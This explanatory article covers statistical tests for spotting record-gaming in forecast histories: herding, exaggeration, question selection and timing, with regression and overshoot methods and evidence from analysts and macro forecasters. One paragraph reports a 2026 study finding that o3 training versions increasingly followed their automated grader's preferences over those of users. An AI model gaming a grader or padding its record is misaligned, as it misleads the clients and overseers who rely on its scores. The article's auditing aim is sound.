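# Statistical tests for detecting record-gaming in an adviser's forecast history

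## What record-gaming is and what a forecast history can show

People who buy forecasts often decide whom to trust by looking at a record of past predictions scored against what happened. Record-gaming means choosing forecasts, or choosing which questions to answer, to improve that score rather than report one's best judgement. Economists have studied the incentives for it among investment managers, stock analysts and macroeconomic forecasters for decades, and the same worry now applies to AI systems whose makers sell predictions. Statistical tests for record-gaming search a forecast history for patterns that an honest adviser would rarely produce. A forecast is honest in this sense if it equals the probability or expected value that the adviser believed, given the information they had at the time.

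Mantic, a London company that adapts existing AI models to forecasting, shows how much a forecasting record can matter to a business. In September 2026 its system finished the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with a four-month horizon, ahead of every human entrant and behind one other bot. The business outlet Inc. Russia reported that investors took more interest and the company raised $25 million. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, says Mantic has also worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector. Metaculus (2026), the platform behind the cup, says its AI benchmark should help organisations understand when they can trust AI forecasts. None of these reports suggests that Mantic gamed its record, but a company in its position has a reason to care about its score as well as its advice.

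A forecaster's score can depend heavily on the questions as well as on skill. The Brier score, a widely used measure, is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster who knows only the correct base rate p of an event, and reports it, has an expected score of p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance.

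An adviser who answers fifty questions of each kind averages about 0.149. Declining the coin tosses would cut that average to 0.0475 without improving any forecast. That reduction is nearly seven times the 0.015 improvement in a year by the AI models compared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute adjusts its scores for difficulty because its forecasters answer different questions, but a raw average includes no such adjustment.

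An adviser can also get a good score by copying a market price. On ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, entrants can see a prediction-market price for some questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the benchmark's own baseline models with and without that price, on an index where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. A client who can look up the price gains nothing from an adviser who repeats it, even if the adviser scores well.

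### The terms of a scored record

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an adviser is well calibrated, about thirty-five of fifty events forecast at 0.7 should occur. The horizon is the time from a forecast to the date its question is scheduled to settle, so a forecast made on 1 March about a question due on 30 June has a horizon of 121 days. Difficulty is how uncertain a question was when it was asked, measured without using the adviser's own forecast or the outcome. A question with a market price of 0.50 is harder than one with a price of 0.97. A declined question is one that the adviser was offered but did not answer.

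The consensus is the average forecast of others, or a market price, that the adviser could have seen when forecasting. The deviation is the adviser's forecast minus the consensus on the same question at the same time. Inc. Russia reported that early in the 2026 cup, Mantic's system gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the average participant gave him about 30%. If that average counts as the consensus, Mantic's deviation was +0.10. He won, so Mantic's forecast of 0.40 earned a Brier score of 0.36, and the average forecast of 0.30 earned 0.49.

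A single entry in the record can't show whether a forecast was honest. Suppose the consensus is 0.30 and an adviser reports 0.40. If the adviser believed 0.50, they were herding, which means reporting a forecast closer to the consensus than one's own belief. If they believed 0.35, they were exaggerating, which means reporting a forecast further from the consensus than one's own belief. The shading factor b measures this as the reported deviation from the consensus divided by the honestly believed deviation. It is 0.5 in the first case, 2 in the second, and 1 if the adviser believed 0.40. Distinguishing these cases takes a long run of outcomes.

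### Where the protection of a proper score ends

A scoring rule is strictly proper if an adviser achieves the best expected score only by reporting the honest probability. The Brier score has this property, and the algebra is short. An adviser who believes p and reports q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the adviser's uncertainty about the question, which does not depend on the report. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p. If the adviser's belief is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25.

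This protects honesty as long as the adviser wants the best expected score on a question that has already been set. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) observe in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most settings outside the laboratory are competitions that reward rank, and they give a two-person example. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, her rival believes 0.9, and whoever scores better wins a prize. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she believes has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has a probability of 0.8. Reporting 0.95 would worsen her expected Brier score by only 0.0225 but quadruple her estimated chance of winning the prize.

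Some contestants have said they play this way. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He said he modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest as saying, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

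Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a contest winner makes honesty strictly best for every forecaster. Such a rule has finitely many possible results, while each forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some misreport must do equally well. They propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds of winning, so the best forecaster sometimes loses.

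Correlated questions make the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden fair coin that decides whether a long series of flips will land heads two thirds of the time or one third. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden state should say 1/2 for every flip. Two gamblers each commit to one state and say 2/3 or 1/3 throughout. Under the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, where closer to zero is better), the honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69 per flip, compared with −0.64 for the lucky gambler and −0.87 for the unlucky one. Over a long series, the honest forecaster almost never comes first. An auditor who saw only that series would also find the lucky gambler perfectly calibrated and the honest forecaster badly calibrated, because the honest forecaster said 1/2 and heads came up two thirds or one third of the time. To expose the gamble,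 the auditor would need several periods with different hidden states.

A threshold distorts reports much as a prize does. For example, the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave the title of "superforecaster" to its top 2%. Suppose an adviser needs a score of 0.05 or lower on one last question to qualify, and believes the event has a probability of 0.7. An honest report of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so it fails either way. A report of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens, so by their own estimate the adviser has a 0.7 chance of qualifying. Someone already above a rank-based cut-off has the opposite incentive, because matching rivals' forecasts stops those rivals from catching up.

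An adviser can defeat the rule without misreporting, by choosing which questions to answer. Even if every answer satisfies q = p, picking questions with a small p(1 − p) lowers the average score. Timing also matters. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that forecasters who prefer early rewards have a reason to overstate the chance that something happens soon.

### Reasons to agree and reasons to stand out

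Concern for reputation is the classic reason to agree with others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy others' investment decisions and ignore their own substantive information. In their model, able managers receive signals about the same truth, while poor ones receive unrelated noise, so agreeing with others makes a manager look able. Agreement also makes failure less damaging, because a manager who makes the same mistake as others can "share the blame", as Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in *Reputational Herding*. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding in this model does not depend on the shared signals, except in degenerate cases.

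The same two economists later worked out how large the distortion might be. In Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), *The strategy of professional forecasting*, everyone starts from a public expectation and each forecaster receives a private, noisy signal. Suppose the public expectation for economic growth is 2%, a forecaster's signal is 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is the midpoint, 3%. Clients who take forecasts at face value will infer a signal of 4% from it, and later judge the forecaster's talent by how close that signal came to actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so they would rather appear to have received a signal of 3%, which they can do by forecasting 2.5%. Measured from the public expectation, b is 0.5.

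When clients recognize that forecasters are shading their forecasts, forecasters blur their information instead, for example by issuing only a "high" or a "low" forecast. These forecasts are less precise but not biased in either direction, so a test for shading would find nothing, even though clients are getting worse advice than the forecaster could give.

Contests have the opposite effect. In the same paper's winner-take-all model, the value of a forecast is the probability that it is exactly right divided by the density of rivals who would also be right. The 2022 contest winner described his own method as nearly the same ratio. Rivals cluster around the public expectation, so moving away from it reduces accuracy a little but leaves far fewer rivals who would also be right. With many forecasters and the growth figures above, the equilibrium forecast is about 3.24%, which gives a b of roughly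 1.24.

In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) reach the related result that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically move her probabilities towards 0 or 1. Well-calibrated people who do this will look overconfident. But moving towards 0 or 1 doesn't always mean moving away from the consensus. The forecaster who believed 0.8 but reported 0.95 passed her rival's 0.9 and ended up closer to it than she had started. A test based on deviations alone could misclassify her, so an auditor should also check calibration.

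AI advisers may acquire such incentives in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They found that, on coding and honesty tasks, the models increasingly followed the supposed preferences of their automated grader over those of users or developers.

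### The traces and the data

Each form of gaming should leave a different trace in a long enough history.

| Form | What the adviser does | Trace | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Reports closer to the consensus than the honest belief | Outcomes land, on average, beyond the forecast on the side away from the consensus | Consensus 0.30, forecast 0.40, events happen 50% of the time |
| Exaggeration | Reports further from the consensus than the honest belief | Outcomes fall short of the forecast, on the consensus side | Consensus 0.30, forecast 0.40, events happen 35% of the time |
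| Question selection | Answers the questions that flatter the score | Declined questions differ from answered ones in difficulty or in expected score | Prices near 0.50 on declined questions, near 0 or 1 on answered ones |
| Timing | Shades forecasts according to when scoring will happen | Errors lean one way at some horizons or for some settlement rules | Events given a 40% chance of happening early do so 30% of the time |

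An average score is useless for finding any of these. An auditor needs the history question by question, with these fields:

- Every question offered, including the declined ones. A list of answers alone hides selection completely. ForecastBench limits the problem at source: entrants must cover 95% of the questions to appear on its leaderboard, and the benchmark fills gaps with a forecast of 0.5, Dominus reports.
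- Each forecast with its time stamp, revisions included.
- The consensus visible at that moment. ForecastBench shows entrants a price ten days older than the one it uses to measure difficulty. Dominus found Brier scores of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer one across 3,175 questions. Measuring deviations from the newer price would mean comparing forecasts with a number that wasn't in the prompt.
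- The scheduled settlement date, fixed when the question was asked. The actual date won't do as a substitute, because some questions settle early precisely when the event happens, and sorting by that date smuggles the outcome into the test.
- The outcome, and which version of it. Statistical agencies revise growth figures for years. Automated settlement brings errors of its own, at a rate of 1% to 5% in one system that Paleka and colleagues cite.

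### The shared null hypothesis

All the tests start from the same assumption, which Ottaviani and Sørensen put as "presumed honest, unless proven strategic". The null hypothesis is an honest adviser of unknown skill. If x is the outcome, f the forecast and I everything the adviser knew at the time, honesty implies

E[x − f | I] = 0.

Under the null hypothesis that an adviser is honest, nothing the adviser knew when forecasting should predict the direction of the error. The adviser knew the forecast itself, the horizon, the market's estimate of the question's difficulty and, if they looked, the consensus. A test checks whether errors are correlated with one of these. Testing for question selection also requires assuming that an honest adviser doesn't choose questions for their effect on the score, since an adviser who does may still answer each one honestly.

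An adviser's skill affects the size of the errors but not whether this condition holds. A brilliant adviser and one who knows only the base rate can both satisfy it. Modest forecasts are therefore not evidence of herding. In the growth example, honest forecasts have half the variance of actual growth because a forecaster with a noisy signal should hedge. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often mistakes this hedging for herd behaviour.

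Rejecting the null shows that the forecasts are systematically skewed, but not why. An overconfident adviser who sincerely trusts a weak signal too much produces the same pattern as a contestant playing for first prize. So does an adviser who never saw the consensus. A flood forecaster may deliberately overstate risks because a missed flood does far more harm than a false alarm, without any concern for the record. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) lists bias as a further strategic motive, alongside reputation and competition for accuracy. Even reputation doesn't produce a single pattern. In the 2006 analysis, it makes forecasters cautious when they are unsure of their own ability, and can make them exaggerate when they know it well.

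## Regressions and overshoot counts that test for herding and exaggeration

If an honest adviser knows roughly what everyone else is predicting, the adviser's errors shouldn't depend on how far the forecasts were from the consensus. An auditor can check this by regressing the forecast error on the forecast's deviation from the consensus. The slope also gives an estimate of the shading factor b.

### From the slope to the shading factor

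Let m be the adviser's belief, c the consensus, f the reported forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 or 0 on a yes/no question. An adviser who shades every forecast by the same factor reports

f = c + b(m − c).

The auditor can see f and c but not m. If the adviser's beliefs are right on average, though, outcomes will average m and can stand in for it. Since m − c = (f − c)/b, the expected error is

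E[y − f] = m − f = (m − c) − (f − c) = (1/b − 1)(f − c).

The slope is 1/b − 1, which is zero for an honest adviser, positive for one who herds and negative for one who exaggerates. Rearranging gives b = 1/(1 + slope).

Suppose an adviser believes 0.80 on a run of questions where the consensus is 0.60, but reports 0.70. The report deviates from the consensus by +0.10. The events happen 80% of the time, so the average error is also +0.10, the slope is +1 and b is 0.5. If the adviser had believed 0.70 and reported 0.80, the deviation would be +0.20 and the average error −0.10, giving a slope of −0.5 and a b of 2.

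The slope is more sensitive to herding than to exaggeration. Halving every deviation gives a slope of +1, while doubling every deviation gives only −0.5. Exaggeration can never take the slope below −1, but heavy herding can raise it without limit. If an adviser copies the consensus exactly, there are no deviations and the slope can't be estimated.

A constant bias, such as probabilities that are always 0.05 too high, changes the regression's intercept but not its slope. Near 0 and 1, the regression will tend to understate exaggeration because the probability scale limits how far an adviser can exaggerate. For example, an adviser who believes 0.95 when the consensus is 0.80 can't double that deviation, because the result would be 1.10.

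The economist Eric Zitzewitz (2001) used regression to study the earnings forecasts of American equity analysts. He found that the analysts, who were often assumed to herd, exaggerated their differences with the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4, which corresponds to a slope of about −0.58. At that rate, an analyst whose evidence justified a forecast 5 cents a share above the consensus would publish one 12 cents above it.

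### Counting overshoots

A few very large errors can dominate a regression. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that ignores the size of the errors and counts only their direction. The auditor calculates their statistic, S, as follows:

1. Set aside any forecast that exactly matched the outcome or the consensus.
2. Take the forecasts that were above the consensus when the adviser published them, and find the share that turned out higher than the outcome.
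3. Take the forecasts that were below the consensus, and find the share that turned out lower than the outcome.
4. Average the two shares.

An honest forecast is the median of the outcomes the adviser considers possible, so it is as likely to be too high as too low. This should be true whether the forecast is above or below the consensus, so S should be one half for an honest adviser. Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst who believes $1.20 publishes $1.10. Earnings will probably exceed $1.10, so the forecast probably won't overshoot. Regularly herding like this pushes S below one half, while exaggeration pushes it above.

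An analyst might have 60 forecasts above the consensus, of which 39 overshoot, and 40 below it, of which 22 fall short. The shares are 65% and 55%, so S is 0.60. If the errors are independent, the variance of S for an honest analyst is one sixteenth of (1/60 + 1/40), which gives a standard error of 0.051. S is therefore almost two standard errors above one half.

Averaging the two sides protects the test against shocks that hit every forecast. Suppose an unforeseen recession lowers a whole year's earnings. Honest forecasts on both sides of the consensus will tend to be too high. Perhaps 70% of those above it overshoot and only 30% of those below it fall short, but the average is still 50%. The same cancellation corrects for analysts who are optimistic about everything, or who forecast a different measure of earnings from the one in the auditor's database.

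The test also avoids the common mistake of taking shared information for copying. Analysts who read the same company accounts will tend to agree, and they will all miss a surprise that isn't in the accounts. *Experts' earning forecasts* overlooked this when it concluded that only copying could explain why analysts' forecasts were much closer to each other than to the actual earnings. S doesn't depend on how tightly the forecasts cluster, so honest analysts who are within a cent of each other should still overshoot half the time.

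Bernhardt and colleagues found that American analysts exaggerate, in line with Zitzewitz's result. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues applied their test to German earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005 in *Do German security analysts herd?* (2008). About 60% of the forecasts overshot actual earnings in the same direction as they departed from the consensus. The pattern also appeared in forecasts for the Neuer Markt, Germany's exchange for young technology companies, during the boom, when analysts were supposedly following one another.

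*Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Broughton and Lobo, 2017) also found exaggeration in forecasts of an American manufacturing index. Broughton and Lobo calculated the consensus for each forecaster as it evolved, using no later forecasts. When they asked an award-winning analyst why he bothered to send forecasts to Bloomberg, he said, "Pride, publicity, and career advancement via name recognition".

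S can also give false alarms. Naujoks and colleagues point out that an analyst who always forecasts last year's earnings plus a small adjustment will look like a herder, even if the analyst ignores the consensus. They checked for this habit and found no sign of it in their sample as a whole. Companies can also distort the count by adjusting their reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts.

### A different count for yes/no questions

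An auditor can't use one half as the benchmark overshoot rate on yes/no questions. The outcome is 1 or 0 and the forecast lies between them, so a forecast overshoots whenever the event doesn't happen. An honest forecast of 0.80 overshoots 20% of the time.

Suppose an honest adviser says 0.80 when the consensus is 0.60, and 0.20 when the consensus is 0.40. The 0.80 forecasts overshoot when the event doesn't happen and the 0.20 forecasts fall short when it does, each 20% of the time. S is therefore 0.20, which looks like extreme herding. If the same adviser says 0.20 when the consensus is 0.10, and 0.80 when it is 0.90, S is 0.80, which looks like extreme exaggeration. The only difference is that the adviser is more confident than the consensus in the first case and less confident in the second.

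The honest value of S depends on the stated probabilities. If F₊ is the adviser's average forecast on questions where it was above the consensus, and F₋ the average where it was below, an honest adviser's expected S is

½[1 − (F₊ − F₋)].

This equals one half only when the two averages are the same.

The remedy is to compare the average outcome with the average stated probability on each side of the consensus. Let Y₊ and Y₋ be the shares of events that happened on the two sides. Then

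G = ½[(Y₊ − F₊) + (F₋ − Y₋)].

G should be close to zero for an honest adviser and is negative for an exaggerator. It is positive for a herder, because events the adviser rated above the consensus happen more often than the adviser said, and events rated below it happen less often. G is exactly the honest value of S minus the observed value, so testing G against zero is the same as testing S against a corrected benchmark. An adviser who puts every probability 0.05 too high still gets a G of zero, because the gaps above and below the consensus cancel.

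Suppose an adviser makes 50 forecasts above the consensus, averaging 0.62, and 35 of the events happen. Another 50 forecasts are below the consensus, averaging 0.35, and 14 of those events happen. The event rate is 0.08 above the average forecast in the first group and 0.07 below it in the second, so G is +0.075, in the direction of herding. But if the forecasts lie close to their averages and the questions are independent, the standard error is about 0.05. Chance could easily produce a gap that large, so an auditor would need a longer record.

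G treats a forecast 0.01 from the consensus the same as one 0.30 away, while the error regression gives large deviations more weight. The regression also works unchanged on yes/no questions, since its derivation only requires outcomes to average m. But the auditor needs standard errors that allow for uneven noise, because an outcome is much less predictable at a forecast of 0.50 than at 0.95.

### Revisions towards the consensus

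Many records contain several forecasts of the same event, which lets an auditor test them without knowing the outcomes. The auditor regresses the change between an adviser's earlier and later forecasts, f₂ − f₁, on the earlier forecast's deviation from the consensus, f₁ − c. An honest adviser's revisions should be unpredictable, because someone who expects to lower a forecast next month should lower it now. A negative slope means that advisers who start away from the consensus tend to revise toward it, which researchers usually interpret as herding.

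For example, an economist forecasts growth of 3.0% when the consensus is 2.0%, and three months later forecasts 2.6%. If this is typical, the slope is −0.4.

But a forecaster who shades her forecast towards the current consensus won't necessarily revise it towards that consensus later. Suppose she believes growth will be 4% and always reports the midpoint between her belief and the consensus. When the consensus is 2%, she reports 3%. Other forecasters then move towards her view, and the consensus rises to 3%. Her belief hasn't changed, but she now reports 3.5%. She has moved further from the old consensus by half her original deviation, so the slope is +0.5 and she looks like an exaggerator.

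A steady exaggerator can look like a herder for the same reason. If a forecaster believes 3% and always doubles his deviation from the consensus, a rise in the consensus from 2% to 2.5% lowers his forecast from 4% to 3.5%, which gives a slope of −0.25. The revision test is better suited to finding an adviser whose pull towards the consensus grows over time.

The auditor also has to choose which consensus to use. Survey respondents submit their forecasts at about the same time and may not see the average until later. A respondent who then learns that everyone else's forecast was lower has a good reason to lower her own. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's*, tried to separate this influence from the effect of shared news. They estimated that when one analyst issues an earnings forecast above another's latest one, the other raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents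 for each cent of difference. They found no support for herding or exaggeration driven by career concerns. Analysts evidently influence each other quite a lot, but some of that influence may be learning.

The usual precaution is to use a lagged consensus, one that was already public when the adviser made the earlier forecast. An honest adviser has had the chance to learn from that consensus, so it shouldn't predict the adviser's later revisions.

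### How noise looks like both herding and exaggeration

Even with a lagged consensus, honest forecasters can fail both regressions, and the two failures point in opposite directions. Clements (2018), in *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?*, demonstrated this with a model in which every forecaster ignores the others' forecasts.

The forecasters in the model are trying to predict a quantity such as economic growth, which follows

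yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + wₜ.

Here φ measures how much of last period's value carries over, and w is a new shock. Each forecaster knows last period's value and receives a private signal equal to the coming value plus an error ε. The best forecast, m, gives the signal a weight of λ = σ²_w/(σ²_w + σ²_ε), so a less noisy signal gets more weight. The forecaster reports f = m + v, where v is noise unrelated to anything else.

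The forecast error and the deviation are

y − f = (y − m) − v

f − c = (m − c) + v.

Because m makes the best use of the forecaster's information, the honest error y − m is uncorrelated with the honest deviation m − c. The noise is uncorrelated with both. That leaves only the noise itself, which enters the error with a minus sign and the deviation with a plus sign. The covariance between the two is −σ²_v, and the slope of the error regression is

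−σ²_v / [Var(m − c) + σ²_v].

Now let the forecaster predict the same event again, with fresh noise v₂. The revision is

f₂ − f₁ = (m₂ − m₁) + v₂ − v₁.

The honest part of the revision, m₂ − m₁, is unpredictable, and the new noise is unrelated to the old. The old noise v₁ enters the revision with a minus sign and the earlier deviation with a plus sign, so their covariance is again −σ²_v. The slope has the same form as before, with the variances taken at the time of the earlier forecast.

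Both slopes lie between 0 and −1. An auditor would read the first as exaggeration and the second as herding, although no forecaster in the model did either. An unusually high forecast is often high partly because of random error. That error doesn't affect the outcome, so the forecast overshoots. It also doesn't recur in the next forecast, so the forecaster appears to move back towards the others.

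This effect can be large. In the error regression, the apparent shading factor is 1 + σ²_v/Var(m − c). If the noise has the same variance as the honest deviations, honest forecasters will appear to double every deviation. The noise would need 1.4 times the variance of the honest deviations to produce Zitzewitz's factor of 2.4 among honest forecasters.

Noise in this sense includes more than careless reporting. Clements shows that it can also come from forecasters who use different models, lean towards their own view of long-run growth, or fear some errors more than others. For example, someone who dreads underestimating inflation will forecast a little high. If the extra amount is constant, it goes into the intercept, but if it grows when inflation becomes harder to predict, it also affects the slope.

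Clements also considers a "noisy information" model, in which each forecaster works from imperfect signals and never learns the true values, even for past periods. The consensus averages out many of the errors in those signals, so it contains information that no single forecaster has, but forecasters in this model ignore it. Outcomes therefore tend to fall between an individual's forecast and the consensus, and the two regressions again point towards exaggeration and herding.

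A timing mistake distorts the results even more if the auditor measures deviations from the average of forecasts that everyone submitted at the same moment. In Clements's main model, this makes both slopes exactly −1, with or without noise, because the deviation then consists entirely of the forecaster's private error, which does not affect the outcome and which the next round of data will correct. Taken literally, the error regression would imply infinite exaggeration, and the revision regression would show forecasters abandoning their entire deviation.

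### What the American survey shows

Clements proposes a further check, adapted from a test by Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002). The auditor regresses the later forecast's distance from the lagged consensus on the earlier forecast's distance from that consensus and on the level of the consensus itself. In his model, noise changes the coefficient on the earlier distance but leaves the coefficient on the consensus level at zero. The check is therefore robust to noise, but not to noisy information or to a consensus that the forecasters hadn't seen.

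He ran all these tests on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of American macroeconomists, using data up to 2013. About 150 people had made at least ten forecasts at each horizon. Because one surprise can affect several overlapping forecasts, he used standard errors that allow for correlation between forecast errors. The table gives the share of forecasters for whom each test rejected honesty at the 5% level, with ranges across horizons.

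| Test and verdict | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Error regression: exaggeration | 58–66% | 30–58% |
| Error regression: herding | 0–2% | 2–3% |
| Revision regression: herding | 57–67% | 34–59% |
| Revision regression: exaggeration | 0% | 0–6% |
| Noise-robust check: either | 17–18% | 13–20% |

Clements argues that his results suggest most of the disagreement among American forecasters comes from noise or limited information. The error regression alone would imply that many of them exaggerate, but the revisions alone would imply that many herd, and rejection rates were lower on the robust check. The results changed little when he required at least thirty forecasts from each person.

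This weakens much of the earlier evidence. Clements lists twenty studies of macroeconomic and business forecasters, of which seven reported herding, ten reported some form of exaggeration, and three found both or neither. The studies used different definitions and tests, so noise could account for some of the findings on each side.

The survey results are what noise would produce, but some forecasters could still have been exaggerating. The robust check rejected honesty for 13% to 20% of the forecasters, when chance alone should produce about 5%. A steady exaggerator can also have a negative slope in both regressions, as in the example where the consensus caught up with the forecaster.

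### Exchange-rate forecasts

*Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper by Allayioti and Garratt, found the same conflict in a different market. They tested forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, using data from 1995 to 2024. They had an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency, most of them at investment banks, and ran separate regressions for each forecaster, currency and horizon.

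The revision test indicated herding in nearly 90% of cases with deviations from the current consensus, but in 46% with deviations from a lagged consensus. A result that depends so heavily on what the forecasters could have seen is poor evidence of herding. Forecasters can learn something new from the current consensus between their two forecasts, and Clements's model predicts a strongly negative slope even if they learn nothing from it.

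The error regression, by contrast, showed significant exaggeration for about 50% of forecasters and herding for less than 2%, according to the results table's averages over currencies and horizons. (The paper's text gives 31% and 18%, which don't match the table.) Exaggeration became more common at longer horizons, rising from 34% of forecasters at one month to 60% at six. S was above one half for 77% of forecasters, but that count includes people only slightly above one half, so it shows the direction of the evidence better than its strength.

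Allayioti and Garratt conclude that the forecasters either don't herd or tend to exaggerate. Currency strategists compete for clients and trading business, so a distinctive forecast that turns out right may benefit them more than a safe one. But the estimated effect is small enough for noise to explain. When Allayioti and Garratt combined the individual regressions for each currency, the slopes of the error regression ranged from about −0.14 to −0.32, which correspond to apparent shading factors of 1.2 to 1.5. Noise could produce these factors if its variance were only 17% to 47% of the variance of the honest deviations.

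These forecasts look noisy. At horizons of one, three and six months, more than nine in ten forecasters did worse than if they had assumed the exchange rate wouldn't change. An auditor who finds apparent exaggeration in a record this weak should suspect noise before suspecting that the forecaster exaggerated strategically.

### Honest overconfidence

Sincere overconfidence distorts the estimate of b as well. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's growth example, the public expectation was 2%, the private signal 4% and the best forecast 3%. A forecaster who wrongly gives the signal three times the weight of the public expectation will expect 3.5%, and may report exactly that.

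This adviser's true shading factor is 1, since the report matches the belief. But the auditor uses outcomes to infer what the adviser should have believed, and outcomes will average 3%. The reported deviation is 1.5 points and the justified deviation is 1 point, so the auditor's estimate of b is 1.5. In general, the regression estimates the adviser's overconfidence multiplied by their shading and can't separate the two.

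There is good reason to expect forecasters to be overconfident. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus underreacts to news overall. The two findings are compatible because each forecaster can overreact to private information without knowing what others have learned.

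If analysts exaggerate strategically, they should do it more when they have more incentive to stand out. Naujoks and colleagues found more exaggeration where more analysts followed a company, which is consistent with competition for attention. They also found less of it among analysts who covered many companies or industries. Both results suggest strategy, but overconfidence could also explain the first. A consensus built from more analysts is usually more accurate, so ignoring it is a bigger mistake. An overconfident analyst who ignores rivals would therefore appear to exaggerate more on widely followed companies, even without trying to stand out.

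### Evidence from brokerage mergers

Honest behaviour can produce every pattern described so far. Strategy is easier to identify when an outside event changes forecasters' incentives but not what they know. Mergers between brokerage houses come fairly close to such an event. When two houses that follow the same company merge, they often have one analyst too many. Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias*, give the example of a merged firm that dismisses one of its two oil analysts. Such mergers reduce the number of analysts following a company for reasons that have little to do with the company's next earnings.

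*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (Kim, Kim and Shim, 2023) used these mergers to test for strategic behaviour. In its model, taken from *Forecast Dispersion in Finite-Player Forecasting Games* (Kim and Shim, 2019), each forecaster cares about accuracy and about distance from the average forecast. In a small group, each forecast noticeably moves the average. If one of four analysts raises her forecast by 10 cents, the average rises by 2.5 cents, so her distance from it changes by only 7.5 cents. In a group of twenty, it would change by 9.5 cents.

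As a group grows, an analyst who wants to stay near the average forecast has more reason to move toward it, while one who wants to stand out has more reason to move away. Adding analysts should therefore reduce disagreement if they have an incentive to herd and increase it if they have an incentive to exaggerate. A merger that removes an analyst should have the opposite effect.

Kim and colleagues found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. The incentive was stronger for companies that few analysts had followed before the merger. This fits the model, because losing one of four analysts changes the others' influence on the average much more than losing one of twenty.

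This finding and the evidence of exaggeration from the regressions and overshoot counts could both be true. Suppose overconfidence leads an analyst to a forecast twice as far from the consensus as the evidence justifies, and she then cuts that deviation by a quarter because she doesn't want to stand out. Her reported deviation is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the justified one, so the regression would show exaggeration even though she shades every forecast towards the consensus.

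The merger evidence has weaknesses too. Hong and Kacperczyk found that earnings forecasts became more optimistic after mergers, apparently because competition fell. If some of the remaining analysts became more optimistic than others, disagreement would grow even if none of them had an incentive to herd. The merged firm also chooses whom to dismiss, and dismissing an analyst with typical views would leave the remaining forecasts more spread out. Even if the result is right, it is about a group's incentives and can't show whether a particular adviser gamed a record.

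An experiment can reveal more about an individual forecaster. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* describes research that randomised the information available to people forecasting company earnings to isolate the effect of herding. An auditor could similarly ask an AI adviser the same questions with and without the consensus in the prompt. The difference would show how much the consensus moved the forecasts, although some of that movement could still be honest learning.

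## Distance from consensus: copying, agreement and added information

The error regression and the overshoot counts use an adviser's deviations from the consensus, so they have nothing to test when the adviser copies it. Auditors who suspect copying therefore tend to start by measuring how close the forecasts are to the consensus. But a client needs to know whether the forecasts contain information that the consensus lacks. Closeness alone can't show this, because a skilled adviser will often be close to the consensus too.

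### Three measures of closeness

Correlation with the consensus measures how closely the adviser's forecasts and the consensus rise and fall together, up to a maximum of 1. The median absolute deviation is the middle value of the gaps between forecast and consensus, ranked by size regardless of direction. The match rate is the share of forecasts within a small distance of the consensus, often half a percentage point.

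The correlation between an adviser's forecasts and market prices depends heavily on the questions. Suppose the forecasts differ from the prices with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, in directions unrelated to the price. If the prices themselves have a standard deviation of 35 points, the correlation will be 0.99. If the adviser answers only questions with prices spread evenly between 40% and 60%, it will be about 0.76. According to Dominus, half the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, so anyone who can tell a near-certainty from a near-impossibility will have a high correlation there.

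Correlation also ignores scale. An adviser who says 30%, 50% and 70% when the market says 10%, 50% and 90% has a correlation of 1 with the market, despite disagreeing by 20 points on two of the three questions.

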